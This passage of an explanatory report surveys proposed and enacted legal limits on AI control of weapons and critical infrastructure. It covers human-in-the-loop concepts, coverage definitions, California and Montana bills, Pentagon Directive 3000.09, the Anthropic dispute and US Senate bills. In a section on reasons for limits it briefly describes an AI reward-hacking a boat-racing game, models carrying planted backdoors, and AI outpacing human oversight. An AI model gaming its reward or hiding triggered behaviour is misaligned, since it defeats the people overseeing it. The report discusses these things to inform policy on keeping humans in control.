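# Legal limits on AI systems that control weapons and critical infrastructure

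## What these limits are and why they are proposed

A legal limit on AI control is a rule that reserves certain actions for human decision. Here, those actions involve weapons and services that a society cannot go without for long: electricity, water, telecommunications, financial markets and emergency response. Under a typical proposal, an AI system could fire at a target or open a circuit breaker only while it has permission from an identified person, who can withdraw that permission. The permission is called a human authorisation, its withdrawal is called revocation, and a task the rule applies to is called a covered function. Legislators in Europe and the United States have written several forms of these rules. Some are now law, others stalled in committee, and one, in Montana, lost its most demanding clause before it passed.

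### Automation, advice and action

Machines ran infrastructure on their own long before AI, using fixed automation, which follows rules that engineers choose. A protective relay on a power line, for example, opens a breaker within a fraction of a second when the current passes a set value, without anyone's approval. The engineer who set that value can work out beforehand what the relay will do in any given case. An AI system usually learns its rule from data instead, and often nobody can write that rule down. California law defines AI as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official bill analysis, *SB 833* (2025).

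Some of the AI systems used in infrastructure only give advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the main grid operator in Texas, describes machine-learning tools that give control-room staff real-time recommendations so that they can decide faster, but the staff still carry out the actions. Other systems act directly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of AI uses by Californian agencies includes software that adjusts the timing of traffic lights on pilot corridors using live traffic data, presumably without a person approving each change. An AI system has autonomous control when it selects and carries out an action with real effects and no human approves that particular action.

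### Humans in, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers describe the human's position relative to a loop, the repeating cycle in which a system senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) gives the example of "fire and forget" weapons, which guide themselves after launch to a target that a person has selected. On a power grid, the equivalent is software that works out how to restore supply after an outage and then waits for an operator to approve the switching. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) recommends this arrangement for restoration because a mistake there can do major harm.

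With a human on the loop, the system acts without advance approval while a person watches and can stop it. A ship's defensive gun may work this way, firing automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor stands ready to halt it. On the power grid, AI might run routine operations while an operator monitors it and takes over if the software misreads a physical fault.

When a system runs out of the loop, nobody approves its actions or stands by to stop them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the US Defense Department reserves the term "lethal autonomous weapon" for systems that, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human intervention. A drone that searches an area for enemy radars and dives on one it finds would fit this definition. On the power grid, an example is load balancing within milliseconds, and Sharma and Pursiainen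 accept that people are physically too slow to take part in it. They add another role, the human in command, who sets the goals and safety limits for any of these systems. One control room may use several of these arrangements at once for different tasks.

A law that requires only a human "in the loop" leaves open whether anyone can cancel an action after that human approves it. A person approves the launch of a fire-and-forget missile but may be unable to call it back. A sailor can stop a ship's automatic gun, even though the gun needs no approval for each shot.

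### What counts as critical infrastructure

The European Union treats infrastructure as critical when it is essential to vital functions of society, such as health, safety, security and economic well-being. Sharma and Pursiainen count 11 sectors in its 2022 directive: energy, transport, banking, finance, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. The American definition, which dates from the USA Patriot Act of 2001, covers systems whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health and safety. California's bill SB 833 uses a version of that definition and names 16 sectors, including dams, chemicals and emergency services, which the European directive does not list separately.

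Neither list includes weapons in use, so separate bodies of law deal with them. Both lists also name industries, but a workable limit has to name tasks. A water company's pumps and payroll belong to the same sector, but only the pumps can leave a city without water. Statutes define this boundary in different ways.

### Three legal forms

A flat ban prohibits AI from performing a function, whatever the safeguards. SB 833 began as one. An early version of the bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 833*, declared an intent to prohibit AI "from making a plan or executing a plan on critical infrastructure". Taken literally, that would have covered tools like those in Texas, since a recommendation to an operator is a kind of plan. By July 2025 the bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, had replaced the ban with a requirement that a human review and approve what the AI proposes.

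That later text permits AI to perform the function as long as its operator meets stated requirements. McNerney took the same approach to electricity and gas utilities in a second bill, SB 1011. It would have required utilities to let qualified staff override an automated system and to have a human approve its use in certain circumstances, according to the analysis in Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026). American policy on weapons also sets conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to a number of news reports, the policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. It does require the military to test them in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

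A general duty of oversight is looser still, requiring someone to supervise the AI but not to approve any particular action. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen read the Act as permitting fully automated operation but requiring a design that people can oversee. Where relevant, this includes built-in constraints that the system cannot override, and overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

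Montana imposes a weaker duty. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires whoever deploys AI that controls critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, the original bill went further by requiring operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time", but legislators removed that requirement.

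The California bills kept their conditions and did not become law. SB 833 passed the state Senate by 37 votes to none, but a committee held it back on 13 August 2026. SB 1011 went to the inactive file on 28 May 2026 at McNerney's request, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). Only the duty to write a policy survived in these two states, though two states are too few to prove a rule.

### Reasons for limits

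McNerney said his aim for SB 1011 was for AI to support human decisions, not replace them (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*). Several distinct worries motivate this aim.

One reason for these limits is that software can repeat a wrong action many times before anyone checks, whereas an operator who misreads a gauge makes one bad decision and may catch it before the next. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI copes with the variation in its training data but can fail in truly new conditions by doing nothing, repeating an old response or behaving erratically. A fault in electricity or communications can spread far because other infrastructure depends on them. Sharma and Pursiainen base their argument on research into accidents and crises, not on measurements of how often AI fails on real grids.

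Many copies of one system can also fail at the same time, because they share the same flaws. Suppose five utilities each employ an operator with a one in a hundred chance of mishandling some rare fault. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five mishandle it is one in ten billion. If all five instead use the same AI model, and there is a one in a hundred chance that the model has a flaw that makes it mishandle that fault, the chance that all five fail is one in a hundred. Real operators share manuals and training, so their mistakes are never fully independent, but the gap is still very large. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists such single points of failure among the risks of widespread reliance on AI.

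Attackers could also take over an AI system. They can corrupt a model's training data or plant a backdoor, so that the model seems to work normally until a trigger sets it off. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has said the country should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Requiring human approval helps against a takeover only if the attacker can't tamper with the approver's screen or stop switch.

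The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection illustrates the more dramatic worry about loss of human control with an experiment in which an AI system learned to play a boat-racing game. The system was rewarded with points, and it could score more by circling in a harbour, crashing and catching fire, than by winning the race. The committee fears the same mismatch between instruction and intent in a system that runs a dam. The game shows how the mismatch arises, but it is weak evidence about dams.

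*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires working means to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, along with enough capacity to deal with obstacles. On this definition, a town loses control of its water supply when its staff can no longer reliably keep the pressure at the level they choose, even if the software at fault has no aims of its own and is far from superintelligent.

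A last reason is accountability. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that when an autonomous system causes a blackout, it becomes unclear whether its designer, its operator or the owner of the infrastructure is responsible. Requiring a named person to authorise the system's actions gives investigators someone to question, although the approval means little if that person had no time to refuse.

### Reasons against them

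The most concrete objection is that human approval slows defence. If the grid needs a correction within milliseconds to stop a cascade of failures, a rule that makes an AI system wait for an operator would cause the blackout it was meant to prevent. The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons could operate where an enemy has cut or jammed communications, and no human can be reached there for approval. Defenders against cyberattacks would also be at a disadvantage if they had to approve every countermeasure by hand. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said that there were more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

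Critics can also argue that limits make services worse. ERCOT credits machine learning with more accurate forecasts and better real-time decisions, and people are an imperfect safeguard because stress and too much information impair their judgment in a crisis. The campaign group Oakland Privacy, which supported SB 833, replied that a single serious incident would cost far more than the oversight. Industry groups led by TechNet opposed the bill. Their main objection was to a duty to report incidents, which McNerney dropped, and they seem to have objected less to the requirement for human approval.

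The third difficulty is that rivals may not comply. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior American military leaders have suggested that the United States may be compelled to build lethal autonomous weapons if its adversaries do so first. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump prioritises winning the AI race against China and has dismissed international guardrails. This concern is strong for weapons, where one side's restraint can give the other an advantage. It is much weaker for a waterworks, because a country that lets AI run its own pumps unsupervised gains no obvious advantage over a neighbour that does not.

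### Four questions for any proposal

Whether a limit addresses these worries, or is open to these objections, depends on whom it binds, which functions it covers, how much human involvement it requires, and what exceptions it allows. These details are rarely clear from its title.

The July 2025 text of SB 833 binds state agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, but not private utilities. It covers AI that an agency uses to "operate, manage, oversee, or control access to" that infrastructure. A human must monitor the system in real time and approve any plan or action before the system carries it out. A broad exception lets the agency review the AI's actions periodically instead if its own oversight staff find that prior approval is "substantially disruptive". Someone must still monitor the system in real time, but the text does not require that person to be able to stop its actions.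 An agency using the exception could therefore replace a human in the loop with oversight weaker than a human on the loop.

The best-known recent call for human control came from Burnham, who told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that nations must rally behind the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems." The official text, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), sets out four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should be a force for good and be kept out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on this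 basis at a summit in November 2027.

The immediate concern was AI that builds its own successors, more than AI that runs power stations. Burnham relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In the letter, which the journalist Josh Self (2026) quotes in *Burnham*, the institute warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it remained "highly uncertain".

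This may be a sensible starting principle, but it could not yet be applied as a rule. It calls on nations and mentions developers but binds neither, and it does not mention the armies and utilities that use AI. It covers "AI systems" without specifying any function. The phrase about stepping in suggests a human on the loop, while "retain control" could equally mean approving every action or setting goals once a year. Read literally, "always" would also rule out the millisecond load balancing that keeps the power grid stable, which Burnham is very unlikely to have meant. Some of the missing detail may come soon, as the AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

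## Defining which systems and functions are covered

A legal limit on AI control applies only to systems that fit its definitions, so a government can support a ban without giving anything up if it defines the banned systems narrowly enough. In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence described autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It then stated that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the ministry seems to have designed the definition to make that statement possible. The ministry has since loosened its wording. The usual American definition is too broad, because it covers missile interceptors that navies have used for decades.

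Loose wording also caused trouble in early 2026, in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic held that large language models were not fit to run "fully autonomous weapons". In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, a defence specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called that position reasonable but objected to the phrase, "because nobody knows what they mean". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and recommends updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them.

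Five systems show how much depends on the wording:

- A ship's close-in defence gun fires on incoming missiles by rules that engineers wrote, and a sailor can halt it.
- A munition flies over an area, looks for one model of tank with a trained image-recognition system, and dives on any it finds.
- A protective relay trips a circuit breaker at a preset current.
- A grid dispatcher, in this case a machine-learning program in a control room, suggests switching actions. An operator clicks to accept each one without checking it.
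- A trading agent learns from market data and places orders for a private investment firm.

### Four ways to draw the line

Lawmakers can define coverage by technique and include only AI. This fits the worry that nobody can write down the rule a trained system follows. It excludes the relay, but it also excludes the ship's gun, which can kill people just as well with hand-written rules. Products that mix techniques are harder to classify. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a Palantir data platform that combines image recognition and language processing with simple alerts that users set by rule. Officials would have to decide whether the law covers the whole product or only some of its parts.

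A functional definition classifies a machine by what it does, such as attacking a target or opening a breaker, regardless of how it works. It covers the gun, the munition and the relay, but not the dispatcher, because an operator makes the final click, even if that operator lacks the time or information to refuse. Functional terms can also be read very broadly. Lundgren and Wood point out that a propaganda chatbot could count as a weapon that selects and engages targets, since it picks out people online and sends them messages.

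A definition based on consequences covers any system that could kill someone or cut off a service. This definition is closest to the reason for having a limit, and it covers a dispatching system whether the software or a person gives the final command. But almost any switch on a power grid can cut off somebody, so the test needs a threshold. California's SB 833 used one for a different purpose, requiring yearly assessments to look for risks of mass casualties or of property damage above $500,000. With a threshold like this, someone must also predict the worst case before the system runs, which is hard for software that may behave unexpectedly in new conditions.

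In a report of 4 September 2026, a United Nations expert group added to its description of lethal autonomous weapons a requirement that the weapon be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) argues that this requirement excludes very little, because lethality depends mostly on use. Even a household hammer can be lethal, and a gun that only shoots down missiles can still kill people when the debris lands on a town.

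The remaining option is to cover a system if no human could have intervened before it acted. Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres a second and the ship's radar first detects it 6 kilometres away. The crew has 20 seconds, which is probably enough to press a stop button but not to study the target and approve each burst of fire. The relay leaves no time to intervene, so this test covers it, although nobody wants to ban relays. The test doesn't cover the dispatcher, because its operator has minutes to think, even though the operator doesn't use them. Time is more useful for choosing a safeguard than for deciding what to cover, because a slow action can wait for approval, while a fast one needs operating limits that a human sets in advance.

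### Weapons: who selects the target

The main American text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by its operator. The definition is based on what the system does and doesn't mention AI, so a purely mechanical device can meet it. A weapon that an operator can override still counts as autonomous if it doesn't need the operator's input. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 version dropped the word "human" before "operator". The change seems to matter little, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

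Under the same directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous when it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. The searching munition looks for a model of tank, so it is autonomous. If an operator had selected one column of tanks and the munition could attack nothing else, it would be semi-autonomous.

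Whether some missiles count as semi-autonomous depends partly on how their crews use them. The Department of Defense classes homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if their crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the chosen targets. An inspector can't tell from the missile itself whether its crew uses those tactics.

The department also excludes several categories, including mines, cyber tools and unarmed vehicles. On Lundgren and Wood's reading, a landmine selects and engages its target, so it would be covered if mines were not excluded.

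The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same test, defining autonomous weapons by their autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and engaging targets. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the Pentagon, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch all use variations of one definition, which is broad enough to cover mundane equipment as well as futuristic weapons. This overlap helps negotiators because it means these bodies disagree much more about how to treat autonomous weapons than about which weapons are autonomous.

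Senator Adam Schiff reused much of the Pentagon's wording in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), a U.S. Senate bill that would hold a named commander accountable for each use of an autonomous weapon. But the bill defines autonomous weapons as those that can "identify, select, or engage" targets alone, while the Pentagon uses "select and engage". Because of the "or", the bill would treat a gun turret as autonomous if it identifies people by itself, even if it then waits for a soldier's order.

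The turret also meets the bill's definition of a "semi-autonomous weapon system", which is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has already selected. Schiff's list of what such a weapon may do alone includes acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets. The bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons from advance review only if they lack the "capability to function as an autonomous weapon system". Under a literal reading, the turret has that capability and loses the exemption. A fire-and-forget missile would lose it too, because it engages its target without further help. The Pentagon expressly classes these missiles as semi-autonomous, but Schiff's list leaves them out. The "or" may be a drafting slip, since the next part of the same definition uses "select and engage".

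Under a second condition, most of the bill's requirements apply only to weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. The ship's gun could therefore be exempt from them, depending on whether its hand-written rules count as AI under the 2020 statute from which the bill takes its definition. One provision, on unmanned weapons that lose communications, applies whether or not the weapon uses AI.

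### Infrastructure: who runs the system and what it decides

SB 833 defines covered systems by technique, function and consequence. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a "covered AI system" is an AI system or automated decision system that a state agency uses to run, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure. California's existing definition of automated decision systems includes software that only gives a score or recommendation to help a person decide. The dispatcher program is therefore covered if a state agency uses it, but not if a private utility uses it in its control room.

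The verb "oversee" may be too broad. A program that watches a dam through cameras and raises an alarm arguably oversees it. Read literally, the bill would require a human to approve the alarm before it sounded, unless the agency used the bill's exception for disruptive approvals. The bill's breadth is helpful in its definition of critical infrastructure, which covers infrastructure whose "incapacity, unintended use, or destruction" would be debilitating. Montana's equivalent mentions only incapacity or destruction. If an AI system opens a dam's gates at the wrong moment, the dam still works, so the event fits "unintended use" better than either of Montana's terms.

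Montana's law, which requires only a written risk policy, sets more conditions for coverage. Under Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-203. Definitions* (2025), "critical artificial intelligence" must be based on machine learning and must make, or be "a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision". The legislature did not define "consequential decision". The statute excludes any system that performs "a narrow procedural task" or prepares material for someone else's assessment. Opening a breaker could count as a consequential decision because it can black out a town, or as a narrow procedural task because it is one step in a manual.

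The law also excludes technology that gives information or recommendations in natural language, if it has an acceptable use policy that forbids unlawful content. If the dispatcher showed its suggestions in a chat window under such a policy, it would probably be exempt, even if the operator followed every suggestion.

Under the Montana Code Annotated, the duty applies only to facilities controlled "in whole or in part" by critical AI. The legislature defined "facility" using a list from a law against trespassing, the Montana Code Annotated's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025). The list is a poor guide to where software could do harm because it was written to protect physical sites from intruders. It includes substations, electrical control centres, pump stations, steelworks, mines and prisons, but not stock exchanges or emergency dispatch centres.

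### The five systems compared

The table applies each test and definition to the five systems as described above. "Yes" means that the system is covered.

| Test or definition | Ship's gun | Searching munition | Protective relay | Grid dispatcher | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique: is it AI? | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Function: does it attack targets or operate equipment? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the operator clicks | No |
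| Consequence: could it kill or cut off a service? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on its size |
| Time: is it too fast for a human to intervene? | Borderline | No, while its radio link works | Yes | No | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, with lighter review | Yes | No | No | No |
| Red Cross | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| HALO Act | Only if its rules count as AI | Yes | No | No | No |
| SB 833 | No | No | No | Only in a state agency | No |
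| Montana | No | No | No | Unclear | No |

The relay shows how a definition can be too broad. The function, consequence and time tests all cover it, but requiring human approval before it acts would leave equipment unprotected during a fault. The ship's gun is a milder case. The Pentagon's definition covers it, but the department exempts from senior review any supervised weapon that defends a crewed ship against fast attacks by targeting objects, not people. Schiff keeps this exemption but withdraws it where the gun's engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure, which reintroduces a consequence test.

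None of the legal texts in the table covers the trading agent. California's SB 833 names financial services as a critical sector but binds only state agencies, and Montana's list contains no financial facility. Only SB 833 clearly covers the dispatcher, but it applies only inside state government and never became law. The weapons definitions were not written for either system, but the two infrastructure definitions also leave them largely uncovered.

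### Definitions fitted to a purpose

Lundgren and Wood doubt that any single definition can serve all these purposes. They propose a broad base definition: a machine-based weapon that, when working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. Lawmakers would then add terms to suit the rule they are writing, such as whether the weapon targets people or objects, how autonomous it is in each function, or whether it operates in a swarm. Without the words "when working properly", a law about weapons that "can" select targets might not apply to one that has temporarily broken down.

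Lundgren and Wood warn against definitions that decide in advance whether autonomous weapons should be banned. Taddeo and Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states to reach a goal. Lundgren and Wood reply that nobody could test such a weapon well enough to use it lawfully, so accepting the definition means accepting a ban. This may overstate the problem, since plenty of ordinary software changes its internal state as it runs. Their objection is stronger against definitions that require a weapon to keep learning after launch.

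Wood and Robbins's group go further and argue that nobody should try to regulate "AI" as such. They sort military AI into decision support, weapons, operational support, and office work, and they show that an objection to one kind often doesn't apply to another. Doubts about the reliability of face recognition, for instance, have little bearing on software that schedules supplies. They advise naming the specific system and its use.

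This advice has a drawback for infrastructure. Some reasons for a limit, such as the danger that many copies share a hidden flaw, apply mainly to learned systems. If lawmakers drop AI from the definition altogether, they have to find another way to exempt the relay.

Others would replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026) that lawmakers need to understand how autonomous a weapon is, not just whether it is autonomous. A scale would help match safeguards to risks, but an official deciding whether a weapon needs a permit would still have to set a cutoff.

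The definition of covered systems may also have to change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that links sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. It also reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that.

The main objection to narrow definitions is that they encourage people to redesign systems to fall outside them. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) documents a similar problem with American controls based on the computing power used to train a model. An executive order under President Biden set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Chinese firms then trained leading models on chips that complied with export rules, and Ukraine's military now uses models about a thousand times smaller than the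 smallest language models. The Chinese case is the better evidence of adaptation. Ukraine presumably chose small models because they run on modest hardware, so its case shows that a threshold can miss dangerous systems even when nobody is trying to evade it.

Gupta and Reddie would define the weaponisation of AI by its effects instead. Their definition covers AI that people deliberately use to harm bodies, data or minds, or to gain an "asymmetric advantage in conflict". It also covers AI that is immediately able to do these things or give material help with them. Developers would find it hard to avoid this definition by redesigning a system, but it is so broad that it could cover even AI that improves weather forecasts, since a better forecast can give an army an advantage.

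The infrastructure texts also have easy loopholes. A supplier in Montana could add a chat window, or split one program into a "preparatory" tool and a simple switch that acts on its output. Drafters could close such loopholes by keeping the main definition broad and putting the narrow terms in exemptions that the operator must show it meets. For example, a rule could cover every system that opens breakers on the transmission network and exempt devices whose response an engineer can state in full beforehand. This would exempt the relay but not a trained model, whatever its supplier called it. Utilities own so many relays that regulators would have to exempt them as a class rather than one at a time.

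## United States rules on human judgment over weapons

The main American rule on human control of weapons is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which the secretary of defense can rewrite without a vote in Congress. In 2026 several members of Congress proposed bills that would turn parts of it into law or go beyond it. The bills followed a public break between the Pentagon and Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons.

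### What the directive demands

Under the 2023 version of the directive, the military must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, the phrase requires people to be involved in the broader decisions about "how, when, where, and why" to use a weapon, but doesn't require them to control it manually (cited in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

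A commander who never sees the target can still satisfy the standard. For example, a commander might study a valley, conclude that only enemy armour is there, and release a munition that searches for one model of tank and picks one by itself. The commander has still judged the place and time of the attack.

The phrase also mainly governs how weapons are designed. A weapon complies if it lets a commander exercise judgment, even if a particular commander does not. A separate provision requires people who use these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

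### Senior review and its waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve it before formal development. Before deployment, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

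Four kinds of weapon are exempt from both stages: semi-autonomous weapons; supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against fast or massed attacks; supervised weapons that protect drones; and non-lethal systems, such as jammers, that act on equipment. The supervised weapons may fire at objects but not at people.

The department can also waive the review for an "urgent military need". Any reviewing official may request a waiver, and the deputy secretary decides. Congress has responded by requiring the department to give it information, but none of these requirements lets Congress block a weapon. The fiscal 2024 defence act requires the department to brief the armed services committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The fiscal 2025 act added annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. Under section 1061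 of the fiscal 2026 act, the department must also notify the committees within 30 days of granting a waiver and state the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to require another notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

The fiscal 2026 act also orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. The assessment could therefore leave out a targeting tool used by a few dozen specialists.

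On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met that deadline. Trump asked for a policy that keeps up with AI's capabilities and respects the chain of command, which leaves wide discretion to loosen or tighten the rules.

### The dispute with Anthropic

By early 2026 the military was using Anthropic's model Claude inside the Maven Smart System, software that sorts surveillance data and flags possible targets. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, the military's use of AI in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, caused friction over the uses Anthropic refused to allow. Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out fully autonomous targeting and spying on Americans, but the Pentagon insisted on using the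 technology for "all lawful purposes".

Talks broke down in February. The Pentagon cut Anthropic off from government contracts and labelled it a supply chain risk, as recounted in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*. The two sides went to court. Hegseth gave the military up to six months to stop using Anthropic's models. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX accepted the "all lawful purposes" terms.

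Those terms make the law the only limit. The directive permits autonomous weapons that pass review, and no statute required a person to approve a strike, so Anthropic was in effect asking for a contractual limit that Congress had never imposed. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced a bill restricting the two uses of AI Anthropic had refused, as well as its use to launch nuclear weapons. The overlap suggests that the dispute shaped her bill, although the use of AI targeting in the war with Iran had also alarmed members of Congress.

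### Four bills

| Bill | Main demand | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | "Appropriate" human judgment and supervision when autonomous weapons kill | The defense secretary can waive it |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | No autonomous weapons outside a list of exceptions | The exceptions, or a joint resolution of Congress |
| HALO Act (Schiff) | An accountable commander, and limits on time, area and targets | Exclusions for fast defence, cyber tools, mines and others |
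| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (House) | Human oversight or approval of lethal force, and non-AI checks of targets for five years | Missile defence is exempt |

Sen. Slotkin's bill would change the least, because its test is the directive's phrase with "and supervision" added. *AI Guardrails Act*, a one-page summary from the senator's office, presents the bill as a prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons "without human involvement". The added words could matter for a munition that flies out of radio range, since the officer who released it has exercised judgment but can no longer supervise it. Even then, the Pentagon could argue that the appropriate level of supervision was none.

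The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, would bar the department from developing, buying, fielding or using autonomous weapons, with four exceptions. Two resemble the directive's exemptions for semi-autonomous weapons and for supervised defence of bases and crewed vehicles. A third allows non-lethal action against equipment. The fourth allows "interception of surface-to-air missiles". Read literally, this covers missiles fired at aircraft but not ballistic missiles fired at a city, which may be a drafting error.

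The secretary would have to certify every excepted system after legal review and realistic testing. For supervised weapons, operators must be able to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The exceptions include semi-autonomous weapons, so the secretary would apparently have to certify ordinary homing missiles too. Certification would also be required before a weapon could be developed, yet the secretary could grant it only after the weapon had completed operational testing. Since testing comes after development, Gillibrand would need to separate the two stages, as the directive does.

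Her bill is stronger on AI that supports decisions. It treats target recommendation as a "high-consequence" use, which would need written approval from an under secretary, the vice chairman or someone more senior. An accountable person would need training, relevant information and the "practical ability" to pause or end the use. The department would have to notify Congress 15 days before it first deployed a category of such AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Because this duty applies to categories, one notice could cover many later systems.

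The HALO Act, a U.S. Senate bill from Adam Schiff of California, would permit autonomous weapons under detailed conditions. Each weapon would have to stay within set limits of time, area and targets, and could not widen them without human permission. If it couldn't finish an attack inside those limits, it would have to stop until people had reassessed the situation. An unmanned weapon that lost communications could not attack targets that an operator had not already selected. The clause lists both individual targets and types of target, so it is unclear whether the weapon could attack a tank if the operator had selected only that model of tank.

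Schiff's bill places responsibility on a "designated commander", who must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". This is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. For a common weapon, that might be a general responsible for thousands of them. An investigator would know whom to question, but the bill also requires this officer's review before a weapon attacks outside its authorised targets, and a general is badly placed to judge a single target. The officer who authorises the particular mission would be a better choice.

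Another clause requires controls that clearly separate what the operator does from what the weapon does. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes an accident in the 2003 Iraq war that shows why this matters. An officer ordered Patriot air-defence launchers to ready status as a preparation, but the order automatically caused the battery to fire on a friendly aircraft.

The HALO Act would apply to weapons already in service. Within about a year of enactment, the secretary would have to tell Congress which ones comply and "immediately cease all use" of the rest. Yet the plan for fixing each of those weapons would have to include any justification for its "continued use" in the meantime, which the Pentagon would surely read as permission to keep using it.

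Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the bipartisan Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios, it would subject intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Any one of the three would be enough, even the weakest, so an officer who watches a screen could count as oversight.

The bill's requirement to check targets is much tougher. For five years after enactment, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. If an image classifier marked a lorry as a missile launcher, for example, an analyst would look for confirmation from a scout or an intercepted message. The check would be weaker if the analyst could simply review the footage that the classifier used, because that could catch an obvious misreading but not a decoy that also fools people.

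This check would slow a campaign but not necessarily cripple it. The United States used AI targeting tools to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Responsible Statecraft. If each check took ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or 21 analysts each working an eight-hour shift. Some checks would take far longer, and a few could not be done in time. The five-year limit is harder to defend, because the checks would end on a fixed date no matter how often analysts were still finding mistakes.

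### Who can lift the limits

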